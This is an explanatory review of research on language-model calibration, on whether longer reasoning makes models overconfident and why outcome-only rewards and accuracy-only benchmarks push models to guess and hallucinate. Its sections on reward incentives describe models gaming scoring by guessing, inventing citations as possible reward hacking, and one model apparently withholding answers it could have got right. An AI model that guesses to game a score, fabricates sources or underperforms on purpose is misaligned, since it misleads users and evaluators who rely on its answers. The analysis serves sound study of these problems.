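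Models' hidden states may be a better guide to whether their answers are right than the confidence they state. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on factual questions had an expected calibration error of 0.178 on one group of benchmarks and 0.542 on another, while a simple probe that read a reasoning model's hidden state at the end of its thinking was well calibrated. The comparison is somewhat unequal because the researchers fit the probe to answers already marked right or wrong, and the model has no such marks when it states its confidence.

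## Does longer reasoning make a model more confident than it should be?

A larger reasoning budget can raise both a model's accuracy and its average stated confidence. Overconfidence is the amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy, so if accuracy rises by ten points and confidence by five, an overconfident model becomes less overconfident even though it states higher confidence. Studies that vary one model's budget mostly find that overconfidence shrinks on tasks where more reasoning produces more right answers. On factual questions, accuracy soon stops rising, but confidence can keep rising.

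### Science questions and factual questions

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked four reasoning models to give a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. They varied the amount of reasoning for two of the models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. o3-mini has low, medium and high effort settings, and they set Claude's thinking budget to their estimate of how many tokens each setting corresponds to. They averaged the two models' results.

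On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 5.5%. If these are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, average confidence rose by about five points, half as much as accuracy. On StrategyQA, whose questions need several unstated steps, accuracy was already fairly high, and neither accuracy nor ECE changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose considerably more, so confidence must have risen more than accuracy.

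Averaged over all five tests, deeper reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. Yet Mei and colleagues conclude in their abstract that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. Some of their results besides SimpleQA support this. As reasoning effort increased, the models gave a larger share of their answers with at least 85% confidence, and answers given with 90–95% confidence became less accurate. Their other main evidence comes from questions that the models never got right.

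### Why always-wrong questions can't settle it

Mei and colleagues selected the questions that a model answered wrongly at all three effort levels. From low to high effort, ECE on these questions rose by 7 points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Since the model got all of them wrong, ECE equals its average confidence, and any rise in confidence counts as added error.

Even a perfectly calibrated model would do badly on this test. Suppose 100 questions look equally hard to a model. At low effort it gets 50 right and states 50% confidence on each. At high effort it gets the same 50 right plus another 20, and states 70%. The model is perfectly calibrated at both levels, but ECE rises from 0.5 to 0.7 on the 30 questions it gets wrong at both levels and falls from 0.5 to 0.3 on the 50 it gets right at both.

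o3-mini's 7-point rise is therefore compatible with better, worse or unchanged calibration overall. It does show that extra reasoning didn't make either model doubt its persistent errors. The result would be more worrying if confidence had risen less on the questions the models always got right, but the analysis covers only the wrong ones.

In another experiment in the same study, a fresh copy of the model reads the first copy's chain of thought and states how likely the answer is to be right. It can't change the answer, so accuracy stays the same. The average ECE rose slightly with a neutral prompt but fell with a prompt to look for flaws, with the largest drop on SimpleQA. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 accounted for the improvement. Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers at 90–95% confidence nearly doubled.

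More reasoning can raise or lower a model's confidence, depending on the model and what the prompt asks for. A prompt to find flaws may lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which reduces an overconfident model's expected calibration error (ECE) without making its confidence more informative. The strictest version of the prompt slightly raised ECE on StrategyQA, where the models were usually right.

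### Guessing how confident experts are

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, argue most strongly that longer reasoning does harm. They measured how well models judge scientists' confidence in climate statements, rather than the models' confidence in their own answers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many statements in its reports with the scientists' confidence in them, from low to very high. Lacombe and colleagues removed the labels from 300 statements and had models guess them. They scored the labels from 0 to 3 and called a model overconfident if its average was higher than the scientists'.

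A model that guesses "high" where the scientists wrote "medium" is wrong about the scientists' judgement. It may have been quite unsure of its guess, but the researchers didn't ask how sure it was. The wording of a statement also gives clues to its label. o3 declined to label all 300 statements one by one and eventually wrote a short program that looked for words such as "very likely" and "suggest". The program labelled 40.7% correctly, while three people without climate expertise got 36.2%.

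Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate of the models without search, at 48.7%. To study the reasoning budget, the researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens on the climate statements and on the International Agency for Research on Cancer's classifications of the cancer risk of various substances and exposures.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Climate statements | Cancer risks |
|---|---|---|
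| Accuracy without thinking | 41.7% | 66.9% |
| Accuracy at the best thinking budget | 45.0% (64–192 tokens) | lower than without thinking |
| Accuracy at the worst thinking budget | 35.7% (768 tokens) | – |
| Accuracy at the largest budget | 41.7% | 62.2% |
| Overconfidence without thinking | 6% | 15.6% |
| Overconfidence with more thinking | 21.3% (384 tokens) | 35.6% (320 tokens) |

The rise in overconfidence is large, but Lacombe and colleagues overstate it when they say that it worsens with longer budgets. The increases they quote end at 384 and 320 tokens, a tiny part of the range they tested. Zhao and colleagues found that the same model often ran out of tokens at a budget of 256, so unfinished reasoning may have contributed to the errors at small budgets. The gain at the best climate budget is ten statements out of 300, and Lacombe and colleagues picked that budget after seeing the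 results.

With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Lacombe and colleagues conclude that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. However, the IPCC's public reports print each label in brackets right after the statement, so a search that finds the statement also finds the answer. The result shows that Gemini can look up a label, but we can't infer much from it about whether evidence improves its judgement.

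### Is calibration worst at a middle budget?

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose that calibration changes with the reasoning budget in three stages. A little reasoning corrects careless mistakes and improves calibration. In the middle stage, which they call "lock-in", the model has settled on a hypothesis and writes mostly in support of it, so calibration is at its worst. With heavy reasoning, the model sometimes abandons a wrong hypothesis. Lock-in resembles the confirmation bias that Zhao and colleagues described in gpt-oss-20b.

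One experiment tested this with 47 trick questions, such as how many days a frog needs to climb a 10-metre wall if it climbs 3 metres each day and slips back 2 each night. (The answer is 8, because the frog reaches the top on the eighth day before it can slip.) Llama-3.1-8B answered under four instructions, ranging from "answer directly" to a full solution that tries several approaches, and then gave its confidence in response to a follow-up question. Adding the reported overconfidence to accuracy gives the model's average confidence.

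| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points | 0.015 |

The reported ECE values can't be right if they describe the same answers as the other columns. ECE averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy without letting gaps in opposite directions cancel, so it can't be smaller than the overall gap. With no reasoning, it should be at least 0.493, over ten times the reported value. The claim that an intermediate budget is worst depends on these ECE figures. The model was most overconfident with no reasoning, and about equally overconfident with light and heavy reasoning.

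Even the reported ECE doesn't follow the proposed curve. Under the formal definition, ECE falls to a minimum at some budget and then rises, but the reported values rise at light reasoning and then fall. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge the mismatch and call the result "partial".

The data are also too sparse to support a curve of any shape. Only 574 of 1,368 responses (42%) were usable, and Hiremath and Hiremath estimate that there were about 40 to 50 at each reasoning budget. With samples that small, each accuracy figure has a standard error of roughly seven points, so the eight-point drop from light to medium reasoning could easily be chance. They also warn that unsure responses may have been harder to score, which would make the model look more overconfident than it is. They tested a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, only without reasoning. Neither Llama is a reasoning model, so the experiment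 tests prompted chains of thought.

In the table, the model stated 95–99% confidence whatever it was told to do. Its overconfidence fell by half from no reasoning to heavy reasoning because its accuracy rose by 28 points. That rise also counts against the theory behind the three stages, whose proofs assume that a model sticks to its first hypothesis, so that more reasoning adds confidence but can't correct the answer.

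Hiremath and Hiremath suggest stopping the reasoning once the model's stated confidence exceeds its estimated accuracy by more than 10 points, but they did not test this rule. In their data the gap was above 24 points at every budget, so the rule, given accurate estimates, would have stopped the model almost at once and lost much of the gain in accuracy.

### Confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones

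A model's confidence can become more useful even as the model becomes more overconfident on average. Suppose a model gets four of ten answers right. With little reasoning, it states 70% confidence in every answer, so it is overconfident by 30 points, and its AUROC (the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half) is 0.5. With more reasoning, it gets the same four right but states 95% for those and 75% for the rest. It is now overconfident by 43 points, but its AUROC is 1, and a user who ignores every answer below 90% would accept only right answers.

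Podolak and Verma (2025) measured this ability to separate answers in *Read Your Own Mind*. They asked R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to answer 270 questions from five tests of factual recall and mathematics, and set its reasoning budget directly. They lengthened its reasoning by appending "Wait", as Zhao and colleagues did. When the budget ran out, they cut off the reasoning and had the model give an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100%.

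Without reasoning, the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.56). With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80 and accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones, or roughly 89% overall, so the model was still overconfident by about 26 points.

Podolak and Verma compared this with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. They sampled ten answers without reasoning, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed

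$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$. If all ten answers to "Which city is the Fitzwilliam Museum in?" are "Cambridge", $H$ is zero. If seven are "Cambridge" and three are "Oxford", it is about 0.61. Higher entropy means more doubt, and the most common answer counts as the model's answer. Ten short answers take about as many tokens as one short chain of thought, so the two methods can be compared at nearly equal cost.

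| | Accuracy, facts | AUROC, facts | Accuracy, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no reasoning | 51% | 0.66 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Stated confidence, about 220 tokens of output | 53% | 0.84 | 56% | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten answers | 47% | 0.89 | 25% | 0.86 |

On factual questions, 220 tokens of reasoning hardly changed accuracy but made stated confidence nearly as informative as sampling ten answers. On mathematics, stated confidence needed about 3,500 tokens to match sampling, but reasoning also doubled accuracy, which sampling short answers did not. Each method's AUROC was computed on a different set of answers, so small differences between them mean little.

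These results are good evidence that some reasoning helps a model express its uncertainty as a number, even when it doesn't improve the model's answers, but the cause is less certain. Some of the gain may come from the prompt, which told the model to keep re-evaluating its confidence while it reasoned and not to overestimate it. A model with no room to reason can't do that. The questions also range from school arithmetic to competition problems, and a model can score a high AUROC on such a mix just by being less confident on the obviously hard ones.

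Podolak and Verma argue that the model has no access to its own uncertainty until it has written out alternatives. They had GPT-4o-mini read the chains and predict which answer would follow. The spread of its predictions had an AUROC of 0.841, against 0.851 for the original model's stated confidence. But GPT-4o-mini has its own knowledge of the questions, and the options it chose from always included the correct answer, even if the chain never mentioned it. The correlation between the two confidence measures was also only 0.57. The experiment shows that the model can't state its uncertainty well without reasoning, but not that its hidden states lack the information.

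Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, also found that more computation raised confidence in right answers. They used a model's confidence to decide which questions it should answer, and more reasoning made those decisions more reliable.

### Newer models at higher effort settings

Calibration in more recent models tends to improve a little as effort rises from its lowest setting, then stops improving. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 at three effort settings on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some require a fiddly calculation, and others concern facts almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. GPT-5's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.141 at low effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high. Guessing at random with 25% confidence would score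 0.1875. Since the Brier score also rewards accuracy, the gain from low to standard effort may come as much from more correct answers as from better calibration.

*When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026) tests models that can ask questions about images. Higher reasoning effort brought the confidence of GPT-5.4 and its smaller version slightly closer to their accuracy, but both remained overconfident, and medium and high effort gave similar results. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) tests whether models can find every correct solution to problems that have several. Longer reasoning lowered overconfidence, partly because models with long reasoning chains became less confident as the problems got more complex, while models with short chains didn't.

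*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked nine reasoning models to estimate 400 population statistics, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious, at up to three effort levels. The models gave a 95% interval for each statistic instead of a probability. A calibrated model's intervals would contain the true value 95% of the time, but these did so only 9–44% of the time. The models gave wider intervals at higher effort, but this did not significantly change how often the intervals contained the true value.

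The average over models may hide some effects, because the models didn't answer the same questions at each effort level. At low effort, DeepSeek's reasoning model gave no usable answer to 88.8% of questions because it ran out of tokens, and those it did answer tended to be easier. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), which tests interval forecasts, more effort generally improved calibration, though GPT-5.1 gained very little.

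### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict disappears when accuracy, overconfidence and AUROC are compared side by side. A dash means the study gives no comparable figure.

| Study and task | Accuracy with more reasoning | Overconfidence or ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues, science | rose | fell | – |
| Mei and colleagues, facts | rose slightly | rose | – |
| Hiremath and Hiremath, trick questions | rose | fell | – |
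| Podolak and Verma, mathematics | rose | – | rose |
| Podolak and Verma, facts | about the same | – | rose |
| Hobor and colleagues, population statistics | no consistent change | no significant change | – |
| Lacombe and colleagues, experts' labels | rose, then fell | rose | – |

Whether longer reasoning makes a model more overconfident depends mostly on whether it also makes the model more accurate. Reasoning can help a model solve a science problem or recognize a trick question, and the additional correct answers narrow the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never stored, so any increase in confidence on such a question widens the gap.

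The two results on facts may not conflict, because they use different measures. As in the example of ten answers, longer reasoning could make a model too confident on average and still make its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The studies also compare different amounts of reasoning. Podolak and Verma started from no reasoning and saw most of the gain on facts within the first 200 tokens, while Mei and colleagues compared low effort with high.

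The expert-label study is a separate case, because a model's guess about how confident scientists are doesn't necessarily change with its confidence in its own answers. The study is still a reasonable warning for people who use a model to judge how well established a scientific claim is.

Findings on length can also be confusing because the model decides how long to reason in some tests, while researchers decide in others. Zeng and colleagues found that a model's longer chains had lower accuracy and lower stated confidence, especially for R1, while expected calibration error (ECE) stayed roughly flat. The model chose those lengths itself and probably wrote more on harder questions, so this shows that confidence responds to difficulty. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, forcing a model to reason longer about the same question brought no reliable gain.

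### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A better test would give one reasoning model the same questions at every reasoning budget, from zero to the maximum, keeping the wording, the way of asking for confidence and the sampling settings fixed. The prompt shouldn't mention overconfidence. The results would include every question, since dropping hard ones could make a budget's results look better than they are, and would count abstentions and unfinished responses separately. The questions would cover both facts and problems that reasoning can solve, with accuracy, average confidence and AUROC reported for each kind.

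The experiment would also need enough questions. Wang and colleagues found that turning on Qwen3-32B's thinking switched about 16% of its TriviaQA answers between right and wrong. At that rate, the standard error of a change in accuracy would be about 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 questions. With 47 questions it would be almost six points, so a study that small can't trace how calibration changes across four budgets.

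A second part of the experiment would also hold the answer fixed to isolate the effect on confidence. The model would answer once, then reconsider how likely that answer is to be right, with different amounts of further reasoning. Accuracy couldn't change, so any change in overconfidence would come from confidence alone. A control could replace the extra reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length, as in *Thinking to Recall*, to show whether the content of the reasoning matters or only its length. Mei and colleagues came closest to this design when they had a fresh copy of the model review a fixed answer, but they varied the instructions and not the length of the review.

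## Why would rewarding only correct answers teach a model to guess?

The usual explanation for why reasoning models answer questions they should decline is that outcome rewards make guessing worthwhile. Let $p$ be the probability that a model's best answer to a question is right (earlier, $p$ stood for the penalty in the scoring rule of Wei and colleagues). An outcome reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Answering scores $p$ on average and abstaining scores 0, so answering is better whenever $p$ is above zero.

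Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $k$ points. The average reward for answering becomes

$$p - k(1-p)$$

which is above zero only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly and there is no penalty for wrong answers ($k = 0$), guessing earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns 0, so the model does better to guess. With a penalty of $k = 1$, guessing earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, so the model does better to abstain. At that penalty, the model gains from answering only when its chance of being right is above 50%. This threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and to 90% with a penalty of 9.

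### What one update does to an abstention

The calculation gives the best policy, but training changes a model only through the responses it samples. Suppose a model trained with GRPO writes eight responses to one question: one right guess, six wrong guesses and one "I don't know". The advantages, which set how strongly the update raises or lowers each response's probability, are as follows.

| Response | Advantage with no penalty | Advantage with a penalty of 1 |
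|---|---|---|
| The right guess | +2.65 | +2.33 |
| Each of the six wrong guesses | −0.38 | −0.54 |
| The abstention | −0.38 | +0.90 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the update discourages abstaining exactly as much as it discourages a wrong guess. The advantages of the seven guesses add up to +0.38, so the model learns to guess. With the penalty, they add up to −0.90, and the model learns to abstain.

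If wrong answers aren't penalized, a question affects training only if at least one of the model's responses is right. When each guess has a 10% chance of being right, eight guesses include at least one right answer 57% of the time. For a stranger's birthday, where each guess has a 1 in 365 chance, that falls to about 2%. Outcome rewards therefore encourage guessing most on questions the model sometimes gets right, and barely at all on facts it knows nothing about. If a model also guesses birthdays, it probably learned to guess from other questions.

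### Errors that begin in pretraining

A model can state falsehoods before any reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 preprint by Adam Tauman Kalai and two colleagues at OpenAI with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, argues that pretraining produces some errors and that they persist because of how developers test models.

The first half of the argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test that mixes true statements from the training data with an equal number of plausible false ones. Any language model can take it, by labelling a statement true if the model's probability for it is above a set threshold. The researchers prove that

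$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is its error rate on the test, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model and the training data give to statements above the threshold. Pretraining tends to keep it small, because a model with a large $\delta$ could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

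Birthdays show how the bound works. Each person has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. If nothing in the data reveals the date, the model can't do much better than a coin flip on the test, and the bound on its rate of false statements approaches 100%. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, so the model does well on the test and rarely misspells words.

By the same reasoning, a pretrained model's hallucination rate on facts without a pattern should be at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen.

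However, the theorem behind the 20% figure also subtracts $\delta$ and some correction terms, including $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. Even if $\delta$ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. The rule is a good approximation only for very large collections of facts. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without prompts or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

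None of this makes hallucination inevitable. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator that says "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. It would be badly calibrated in the sense used here, because its output would not match the distribution of its training text. In a talk about *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala said that post-training could in principle eliminate hallucination.

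The pretraining argument also can't explain why a reasoning model would hallucinate more than its starting model, since both come from the same pretraining. Reasoning even removes one type of error that the researchers discuss. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. But reasoning can't recover a fact that the model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

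### Why guessing survives post-training

The same reward calculation applies to benchmarks. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, the best strategy is always to answer. The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, rates responses from 1 to 10, but its instructions may place "I don't know" below a fair response that contains a hallucination. On tests scored this way, a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and developers choose training data and methods partly by these scores.

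Benchmarks influence a model only indirectly, through those choices, and OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Outcome rewards act more directly because they put the same right-or-wrong grading into training. According to IBM Think, IBM engineer Chris Hay said on a company podcast that reinforcement learning penalises models for abstaining and rewards them for guessing.

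OpenAI's summary illustrates the problem with two of its smaller reasoning models on SimpleQA. The last row can be calculated from the others.

| Per 100 questions | GPT-5 thinking mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained | 52 | 1 |
| Error rate on attempts | 54% | 76% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini above GPT-5 thinking mini. o4-mini attempted 51 more questions and had two more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. With one point for a right answer, GPT-5 thinking mini scores higher if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points.

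The comparison shows how much an accuracy score can hide, but it doesn't show that outcome rewards made o4-mini guess. Both are reasoning models, and OpenAI's summary doesn't explain how their training differed. If OpenAI used outcome rewards for both, as seems likely, then something else in GPT-5 thinking mini's training taught it to abstain.

OpenAI also points out that it can be easier for a small model to know its limits. Asked a question in Māori, a model that knows no Māori can simply say so, while a model that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer. This fits the low hallucination rates of some very small models on AA-Omniscience.

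### Telling the model the penalty

The researchers propose that each benchmark question state a confidence target. The instructions would tell the model, for example, to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. They would also say that a wrong answer loses 3 points, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. For a target $t$, the penalty is $t/(1-t)$, which is the earlier threshold formula solved for $k$. (The preprint lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but the formula gives 3.) Several human exams have used similar penalties, including older versions of the American SAT.

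Stating the penalty matters because nobody can agree on a single correct one. A wrong guess about a lift's weight limit could do much more harm than a wrong guess about an acronym. If a benchmark doesn't state the penalty, a model that rarely guesses wins under some penalties and a model that often guesses wins under others. If it does, one model can do best under all of them by adjusting how often it answers. The researchers also want to change the scoring of existing benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, because they doubt that a few extra hallucination tests can outweigh many accuracy tests.

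The peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment that tested a simple method of reducing hallucination. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered SimpleQA questions twice, then judged whether their two answers agreed. If the answers agreed, the model gave the first one; otherwise it abstained. Under ordinary scoring, the method reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the method scored higher than the plain model at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for wrong answers. At a penalty of 0, the model instead picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

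The models abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, though not often enough. Without the method, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of a model's attempted answers were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. The models could broadly follow the instruction, but they overestimated their chances. Kalai and colleagues also report that GPT-5 mini was more accurate than o4-mini once the prompt stated the scoring, which suggests that GPT-5 mini had been withholding some answers it could have got right.

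The experiment shows that a stated penalty would make evaluators prefer a more careful system, but it can't show that developers would train more careful models as a result.

### Objections

In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing agrees that confidence targets would reduce hallucination but worries about the effect on users, who want confident answers to any question. Xing adds that working out whether an answer is certain enough takes more computation than guessing, so companies have commercial reasons not to do it. This objection to the remedy strengthens the explanation, since user preferences would be another incentive to guess. But companies do release cautious models, such as GPT-5 thinking mini and Gemini 4 Argon.

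Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, said on the same podcast as Hay that a model that says "I don't know" to everything isn't useful either, and that even with better scoring, models will still need tools that check their statements against evidence. The proposed scoring addresses her first worry, because a model that always abstains scores zero and any model that answers well above the threshold scores more. Another possible remedy is to change pretraining so that it penalizes "I don't know" less than a wrong prediction. Vempala told IBM Think that this might damage models in unforeseen ways, because researchers don't fully understand why next-word prediction works so well.

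A more basic objection is that many false answers aren't guesses from ignorance. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description that fitted two similar scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. For example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" can't be Einstein, so the answer must be the other candidate, Enrico Fermi. Across 2,925 questions, error rates in one setup ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% for eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. The models often chose the wrong scientist even though they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts.

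A second test had 500 everyday problems, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed. A DeepSeek model got 182 problems wrong and a Gemini model 18. Hu and colleagues suggest that common associations from pretraining, such as short distances with walking, override the detail that determines the answer. Every problem offered two choices, so the models could not abstain, and the prompt contained the information needed to answer. A penalty for wrong answers would help with such mistakes only if the model could detect that it might be wrong.

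### What the incentive leaves unexplained

Rewarding only correct answers gives a model a reason to guess when it should abstain, but it doesn't explain why a model would overstate its confidence. Suppose the model writes its answer and then states how confident it is. The answer has already determined the reward, so the model gets the same reward whether it adds "20%" or "95%". A single update can raise or lower the stated confidence by chance, since it changes the probability of every token in the response, but these changes average out to zero over many samples. This agrees with Zeng and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning improved calibration on reasoning tests.

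A model that learns to guess from this incentive should attempt more questions, get a few more right and get many more wrong. The change from o1 to o3 on PersonQA follows this pattern. DeepMath-Zero's loss of accuracy on TriviaQA doesn't, because more guessing can't make a model answer fewer questions correctly.

Developers mostly apply outcome rewards to mathematics and code, so for these rewards to make a model guess on factual questions, the guessing has to carry over from those subjects. The evidence that it does is mixed. In a study by Shi and colleagues, outcome-reward training made a chat model refuse far fewer unanswerable word problems, but those problems are still mathematics. In broader tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, the training hardly changed how often the Tülu models abstained. A more direct test would be to train a model on mathematics alone and count its abstentions on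 answerable factual questions before and after.

The closest thing to a test outside mathematics is *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, in which Naboulsi (2026) asked whether models invent references because training rewards answers that look well sourced. He registered his predictions in advance and put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve open models, including pretrained models and versions from later stages of their post-training. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones and some had none.

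The overall rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in post-trained models but not in pretrained ones, a difference of 47.8 percentage points. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length alone doesn't explain the rise.

Naboulsi expected post-training to raise the rate of invented sources most on the questions where the incentive to invent one was strongest. That pattern would have been the clearest evidence that an incentive was responsible, but he didn't find it, even after adding three models. His conclusion is "possibly, but not proven". Another possible explanation is that post-trained models are better at following an instruction to cite something. He also didn't change any training reward, and the post-training he studied was mostly ordinary fine-tuning and preference training, so we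 can't learn much from his results about outcome rewards in particular.

### Li and Ng's three theorems

Li and Ng, who found that the reasoning model R1 did worse than V3, offer a different account of how outcome rewards cause hallucination. None of their three theorems involves abstention.

The first is about noise. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a wrong response produces no update and a right one produces an update in some direction $G$. If the model is right with probability $p$, the update has variance

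$$p(1-p)\,\lVert G\rVert^2$$

This variance shrinks as $p$ falls, contrary to the theorem's claim that it is "extremely high" for small $p$, which would make training unstable. The noise grows only relative to the average update, a point also made in the proof.

| Chance of being right | $p(1-p)$ | Standard deviation divided by average update |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 3 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 10 |

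The theorem is right that a model learns slowly and erratically from problems it rarely solves, though GRPO partly changes this by rescaling the rewards within each group. But this kind of noise is no more likely to push the model toward false statements than true ones, so the theorem doesn't explain why hallucination in particular would increase.

The second theorem is about entropy, a measure of how widely a model's responses vary. To find rare right answers, a model must keep trying different ones, and Li and Ng argue that this variety raises the risk of false statements. The theorem shows that successful learning requires varied responses, but not that outcome rewards produce them. Once a model has found a right answer, the reward favours repeating it, which reduces the variety. Qwen3-14B, one of the models Yao and colleagues tested, seems to have become more likely to repeat the same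 wrong answer, the opposite of what the theorem would suggest.

The third theorem concerns a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a question. Every response earns 0, so training never changes the answer. Li and Ng call this a spurious local optimum, although their proof notes that it is strictly a minimum, surrounded by a flat region where the reward doesn't push the model in any direction. The theorem is correct and explains why a confident error can survive training. It doesn't explain how a new error would appear, because the reward never directly makes a wrong answer to that question more probable. Training also wouldn't change the answer of a model that always says "I don't know" to a question, since that earns 0 every time too.

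The second and third theorems also give opposite explanations, since one attributes hallucination to a model that varies its answers and the other to a model that has stopped varying them. Both can happen on different questions, but neither theorem implies that reasoning models would hallucinate more overall. The expected-reward argument is a better explanation because it at least identifies something that the training makes more probable.

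### FSPO: rewarding each supported step

Li and Ng also propose a remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), which rewards the chain of thought as well as the answer. The training data include Wikipedia passages for each factual question. A checking model compares every sentence in the chain with these passages and scores it 1 if they support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither, as with a sentence like "Wait". The total reward is the average sentence score plus the usual 1 or 0 for the answer. For example, if the passages support four sentences in a ten-sentence chain and contradict one, the average is 0.3, so the response earns 1.3 with a right answer and 0.3 with a wrong one.

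FSPO then corrects the GRPO update sentence by sentence. It reverses the sign of the advantage for false sentences in a response with a positive advantage, and for supported sentences in a response with a negative advantage. In the earlier Mount Everest example, the update would now lower the probability of the sentence that put the mountain in Arizona, even though the answer was right.

Researchers trained three small models on 2,000 factual questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of truthful or correct responses before and after training.

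| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 | 65.2 → 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 | 73.2 → 89.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 | 77.5 → 86.2 |

These are large gains, but the table compares FSPO with models that had no further training, so it doesn't separate the effects of the step rewards and ordinary reinforcement learning. Li and Ng compare FSPO with plain GRPO only in graphs, for Qwen2.5-7B-Base. FSPO did better on both HaluEval and MATH-500, a mathematics test. It also did better than a version of GRPO that added the sentence scores to the reward but didn't correct individual sentences, which suggests that the correction itself helps. Some of the gain on HaluEval may come from learning the required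 format.

Adding factual training questions improved accuracy on HaluEval up to 2,000 questions, but accuracy was mediocre with 4,000 and 8,000. The method also needs reliable passages for every question, and Li and Ng tested it only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

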